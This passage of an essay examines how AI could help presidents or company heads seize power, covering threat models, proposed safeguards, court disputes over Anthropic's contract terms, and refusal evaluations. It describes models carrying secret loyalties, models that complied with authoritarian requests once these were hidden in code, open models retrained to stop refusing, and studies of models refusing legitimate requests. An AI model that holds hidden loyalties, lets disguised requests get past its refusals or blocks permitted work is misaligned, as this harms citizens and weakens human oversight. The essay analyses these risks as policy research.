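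These effects are large by the standards of political persuasion, but participants in both studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A government would have to get voters' attention first, and its opponents could run chatbots of their own. Orbán's allies controlled much of the Hungarian media, but he still lost to a candidate whose campaign relied on social media.

However, small shifts in the vote can matter a lot when a leader is close to a threshold. In 2014 Fidesz won 133 of 199 seats, exactly the number it needed for the two-thirds majority required to amend the constitution, and it lost that majority in a by-election the following year. A swing of a few percentage points in a few districts could have decided whether Orbán's party could amend the constitution without other parties' votes.

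Persuasion may also be easier for AI to learn than strategy. Davidson said on AXRP in August 2025 that language models are trained on many examples of persuasive conversation, but that political planning provides no quick, reliable signal of success. He therefore expected AI to learn strategic planning later than coding and mathematics.

### Revenue that does not come from citizens

Davidson and colleagues compare AI to oil. Governments funded by natural resources often become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing productive citizens. If a government could raise enormous sums by taxing AI companies, its leader would have less economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, and citizens would have less power to resist.

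Venezuela fits the comparison, since oil money paid for much of what Chávez offered his supporters. But Venezuela had been an oil-rich democracy for four decades before he took office, and Hungary became less democratic without oil. Unearned revenue seems to help leaders who are already removing checks on their power more than it creates such leaders. In the United States, taxes on individuals' incomes and wages still provide most federal revenue, so any such effect is probably not imminent.

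### Would the incumbent have better AI?

Much of this help would also be available to opponents. AI could read a 300-page bill overnight for an opposition party, or help a court find a clause that would weaken the court. Davidson and colleagues accept that if everyone had access to the same capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country. Their argument about backsliding therefore depends heavily on such a group having exclusive access to those capabilities.

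They give several reasons to expect it. The cost of developing the most advanced models is rising about 2.5-fold a year, which could leave very few developers. A government might also merge developers into one national project, as a US congressional commission has proposed. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay would matter more if AI began to automate AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. A president might get early access while judges and opposition legislators waited for the public version. Even with the same model, a president with more computing power could run many more copies or let each one work for longer.

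Some trends work against concentration. Davidson and colleagues note that only four groups developed the most expensive models up to 2020, while more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls about threefold each year. But Davidson and colleagues think the pressures towards concentration are stronger.

Events in 2026 support part of their case. In April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with added safeguards. So a few organisations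 did have much better AI than everyone else, but only briefly and mostly in one field. Anthropic also decided who got the model, so a president who wanted sole access would have had to overrule the company.

Davidson is less confident about exclusive access than about singular loyalty, and said on AXRP that it is "a lot less clear" that a leader could carry out a coup with exclusive access alone. He thinks the most obvious use of such access would be to get political and technical advice on how to deploy loyal AI in the army and the civil service. Alternatively, a leader could run a secret programme that uses automated factories to build new weapons very quickly, but he says this relies on "more sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI.

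### What has held incumbents back

Chávez and Orbán both seem to have had enough people willing to carry out their plans. They gained legislators to pass their laws by winning elections, and then appointed judges to uphold them. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and identified three causes: polarisation, the ruler's control of the legislature, and abuses gradual enough to divide and disorient the opposition. Their list does not include disobedient officials. AI that obeyed the leader would therefore have solved a problem that neither man had, at least while he was winning elections.

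Obedience matters more once a leader starts to lose. By 2024 Maduro needed officials to announce a false election result and soldiers to suppress the protests that followed. AI could have done some of this work without the risk of defections.

AI could also affect the causes that Haggard and Kaufman identify. Davidson and colleagues expect it to cause job losses and create divisive new issues, such as whether AI systems should have rights, and both could deepen polarisation. An AI strategist could help a leader choose steps small enough to avoid uniting the opposition. Haggard has since argued that courts can check a leader only as far as the public supports them in doing so (European Center for Populism Studies, *Prof. Haggard*). If he is right, propaganda against judges could weaken courts more than replacing judges' clerks with AI loyal to the leader.

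This work by Haggard and Kaufman does not cover AI, and political scientists who write about AI and democracy have often focused on dangers other than leaders entrenching their power. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) worry that AI-written messages will mislead elected officials about what voters want, and that disinformation will erode trust. An incumbent could exploit both, but so could foreign governments and private groups.

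American institutions may also be harder to capture than Hungary's. A Hungarian party with two-thirds of the seats in the single chamber can rewrite the constitution, but a US amendment also needs approval from three-quarters of the states. In *Democratic Decline in the United States*, Kaufman and Haggard compared the US with Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary and thought American institutions might prevent a slide into electoral autocracy. They still found striking parallels in polarisation and in how leaders tried to exploit elected office.

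### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

Davidson put the chance of any kind of AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent in an AXRP interview, and called the number "very made up". He gave no time period. He considers several of the conditions likely, including a handful of companies developing superintelligent AI and company heads wanting more power. He then gave about two less likely steps a chance of roughly 40 per cent each. Two such chances multiply to 16 per cent, but he called the result "about 10%".

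The uncertain steps Davidson discussed mostly concern companies, such as whether a company executive would do something as egregious as building secret loyalties into AI, and whether the plan would work. While speaking, he noticed that incumbents offer a separate route and that perhaps he should add the two risks, which would give a higher figure. His 10 per cent estimate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from presidents in particular.

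He thinks countries such as China and Russia face a much greater risk of an executive coup, because their leaders have already completed "the first half or more" of the process. In China, he said, the result might look more like cementing the existing system than like a coup. Democracies could refuse to sell advanced AI to autocracies, but he expects this would only delay them, since China will develop its own and could sell it to others.

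Davidson did not say whether an incumbent or a company head is more likely to succeed. The company head has exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it. But the company head would have to hide the AI's loyalty from employees, auditors and the army, possibly for years, while a president who openly demands loyal AI would not. If the company kept an old model, someone could use a new testing method to discover its secret loyalty long afterwards.

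## Whose orders government AI should follow, and who can change the rules

Government AI that obeyed only the president might be legal in the United States. According to unitary executive theory, the president controls the whole executive branch because Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in "a President". Court disputes have mostly been about dismissal, since a president who can dismiss officials at will can usually direct them. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect the members of independent agencies from dismissal without good cause.

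The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026, finding by six votes to three that President Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). When Trump dismissed her in March 2025, he told her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ruling affects about two dozen agencies, according to Schonfeld's *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it leaves the president "with far greater power than ever before". The Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026).

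Rozenshtein sets out the democratic case for obedient AI, although he rejects it. The Supreme Court has reasoned that only the president and vice-president are elected by the whole nation. If that entitles the president to control the executive branch, then AI that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would make government more accountable to voters. This argument has some force, because people who elect a president to change immigration policy have a fair complaint if officials they never chose stall it. Rozenshtein replies that bureaucratic friction, professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects the country from tyranny.

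The two sides disagree mainly about lawful orders. Unitary executive theory does not entitle a president to order crimes, and Article II requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". So a supporter of the theory could want AI that carries out every lawful policy but refuses to arrest legislators. It is harder to settle who decides what is lawful. In February 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive-branch employees. AI that followed the president's interpretation of the law would offer little protection against the president.

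A president has a stronger claim to the obedience of military AI, because the Constitution also makes the president commander-in-chief. When Filan raised both arguments on AXRP, Davidson answered mainly about the military. He thinks the Constitution's design clearly limits the president's control of the armed forces, so a robot army that obeyed the president alone would violate its spirit. But the framers did not have robots in mind, and Davidson was not confident that the text would make such an army illegal. Filan added that the current Supreme Court gives more weight to the text than to the framers' intentions, which would help the president.

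### How the proposed safeguards would work

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They argue that AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, as earlier scholars often assumed. Future agents could also consult lawyers in hard cases. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that comply, partly because immunity rules often shield officials and the state from lawsuits. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before using AI agents, governments should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

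An AI system that follows the law should have refused an order to drag legislators out of the chamber in Seoul, but it would have helped force Hungary's judges to retire at 62, because the law required it.

A model specification could cover some of this gap by forbidding help with an illegitimate seizure of power even when it is legal. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic compares its model Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed. OpenAI's Model Spec is less direct. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as stating that models should not erode civic participation. Companies write these documents and could write different ones for military customers. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to show the full specification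 of any military model to several outside parties and to publish a redacted version.

Davidson and colleagues also propose that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. This would recreate the bottlenecks that slowed Yoon's troops. The safeguard works only if some of those people are independent of the president, but Yoon's defence minister was on his side. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing weapons so that they don't work in certain places. A geofence around the legislature would not depend on anyone being brave enough to refuse an order, provided that the president could not order an engineer to remove it.

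Buying military AI from several companies protects mainly against secret loyalties. Davidson gives the example of a robot that OpenAI's system controls and Anthropic's system can shut down. This would also hinder an incumbent who had captured one supplier. But a president who openly demands obedience can play suppliers against each other, and Davidson thinks a few competing companies could have little bargaining power. Companies can also forbid certain uses in their contracts, but they may not know when the government breaks those terms, because government contracts often prohibit them from keeping any data, according to Forethought.

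Courts and legislatures could use AI of their own. In their research agenda on executive-branch AI, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could automatically comply with court orders and subpoenas, send updates to congressional committees and report abuses to Congress. They also ask whether AI could help Congress draft legislation quickly enough to respond to an abuse. Forethought proposes logging government use of AI, making the logs federal records and having AI flag suspicious activity to an oversight body. Logging could reveal an abuse but not stop it, so it would help only if a court or legislature could still act on the information.

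### Do current models refuse?

Martorell and colleagues gave 24 models, half American and half Chinese, 576 requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent of those in which the user wanted somebody else to lose power, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user wanted to take somebody else's power for themselves. For this last type, refusals rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Average refusal rates for individual models ranged from 1 to 35 per cent.

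These results do not show that most models would help with most coups. The requests specified no illegal methods, and some were as mild as seeking a promotion that would displace a superior. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave them no government role. It is mildly encouraging that models refused already powerful users slightly more often and were more reluctant to help a user who claimed to be an AI agent. That reluctance could matter in an automated bureaucracy, where many requests would come from other AI systems.

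Andrew Hall tested whether AI models would help with authoritarian projects. Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval* reports that some leading models refused when he asked directly, but all of them complied when he hid the request in code. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts 96 requests from his test, on subjects including military coups, election manipulation and the suppression of opponents. *The Alignment Tax*, from the commentary site Live in the Future, reports that refusal rates for 20 models in Hall's test ranged from 91 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

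An incumbent would probably use Hall's second method without trying to disguise anything. Someone building a system to track opponents doesn't have to tell the AI that writes the database what it is for. Davidson and colleagues expected this problem, since parts of a coup can look like lobbying or routine security work, and they recommend reviewing users' activity over many sessions. The range of results across models matters as much as the average, because a government can choose the model that refuses least.

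### When following the law is the wrong rule

Davidson suggested on AXRP that when both sides in a crisis claim the law supports them, AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, he said, the AI would join a coup that the judges supported. Filan objected that good faith is hard to define, and Davidson replied that AI can work with vague standards, as people do.

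That is a fair reply about the AI's abilities, but after Chávez packed Venezuela's Supreme Court, his government would probably not have ordered anyone to train its AI to disregard the court's rulings. The rule would help only if developers built it in before the court was captured and the government could not retrain the system afterwards. A president might not need the court, either. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the US executive branch, needs reform so that biased opinions cannot authorise harmful uses of AI.

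Filan also worries that AI could follow the law too well. The United States exists because colonists broke British law, and he thinks it is probably good that parts of a state can sometimes break away illegally. Davidson had assumed that a sensible, nuanced version of current law would leave enough room for change, but he conceded that in practice it might "lock in too much". He also pointed out that governments cannot avoid the question. If California illegally declared independence with broad public support, an automated army would respond in some way, and its designers would have determined how, perhaps without realizing it. Davidson said that ideally the AI would act wisely and weigh everyone's interests. That would give it a great deal of political discretion, which requiring AI to follow the law was supposed to prevent.

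Current models already show some of the rigidity that Filan fears. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. In most cases they discussed the reasons against the rule, but they often refused anyway. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models for material criticising governments. *An Export We Don't Want* reports that they refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14 per cent of requests about freer ones. An incumbent who had already criminalised dissent would benefit from both kinds of refusal.

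Law-following AI can be less rigid than this. The proposal by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors requires government AI to refuse illegal orders, but it doesn't require a citizen's chatbot to enforce every rule, so a protester could still get help from one. However, orders to suppress an illegal uprising are often lawful. Human soldiers have sometimes refused such orders anyway, while robots that refused only illegal orders would carry them out.

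### Effects on other AI risks

Davidson thinks most measures against coups also reduce the risk that misaligned AI seizes power. Examples include testing models, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large uses of computing power. He thinks the two goals conflict mainly over how many organisations should develop the most advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single national project could ease the race between developers, invest more in safety and guard its models better against theft. It could also give a few people exclusive access to those models. Davidson told AXRP that a very well-designed project might still be safer than the present, when little would stop a president from demanding AI without guardrails, but he would prefer several regulated companies.

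Sharing AI widely creates a similar problem, since it weakens a leader's advantage but could give terrorists dangerous capabilities. Davidson and colleagues would restrict military AI to several government bodies and share tools for political strategy much more freely.

Training AI to refuse its commanders also carries a risk, because people need to be able to correct the AI if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AI system could refuse an order and still let people shut it down, which would preserve most of the benefit of refusal. But if the president could retrain the system after every refusal, it would soon stop refusing.

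### Could an incumbent remove the safeguards?

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures. They still expect the measures to help, partly because many leaders may be opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. They also argue that leaders would need someone else's agreement to remove some safeguards. For example, they write that governments "cannot unilaterally alter terms of service" for the AI they buy.

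A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested this claim in 2026. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to relax the terms. The administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

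On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation". According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the retaliation was for the company's public criticism of the administration's position in the negotiations. Lin permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

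The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in the parallel case, over a label that was imposed under a 2018 supply chain law and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The court upheld the label by two votes to one, rejecting Anthropic's arguments that it was arbitrary, unauthorised and unconstitutional, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and had not punished the company for supporting AI regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic said it was considering further review.

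The claim by Davidson and colleagues was literally correct, because the Pentagon could not rewrite the contract itself and had to ask Anthropic, which refused. But the government could stop buying from Anthropic, penalise it and turn to a competitor. Contract terms would therefore restrain a president only if every company with good enough AI insisted on similar ones, and each now knows that refusing may lose it government business and bring penalties.

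According to the appeals court, the restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The court treated this as evidence for the Pentagon's claim that relying on Claude was a security risk. So a safeguard that works can give the government a legal reason to exclude the company that built it.

A president may not need an AI company's cooperation. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama, because anyone can download and run it. A government could also retrain such a model to stop it from refusing requests. The retrained model might be weaker than the best commercial AI, but it could be good enough to screen officials' messages.

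The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government answers to voters for how it fights wars, and Anthropic does not. Company rules that block an illegal order could also block a lawful operation that the public supports. Legislation would answer this objection better than contracts, because Congress is elected too.

But the dispute had some of the effect of a public resignation. Anthropic's refusal showed Congress and the public which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open, and Forethought credits the conflict with drawing Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. A president who wanted obedient AI for a coup might prefer to avoid such a fight, and would have less reason to start one if the available models already accepted all orders.

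Rules inside the executive branch are easier to remove. A Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. An executive order from Trump requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought wants Congress to put those requirements into law. Until it does, a president can change them, and the executive branch decides which models count as neutral.

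A statute would last longer, but a president can veto limits on presidential power, and Rozenshtein doubts that a divided Congress could override the veto. Forethought sees an opportunity to attach limits to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year, since a president who needs the money may accept them. But the administration would interpret those limits and could classify the AI systems they covered. Congress would need access to the systems' logs to find out whether the Pentagon was complying.
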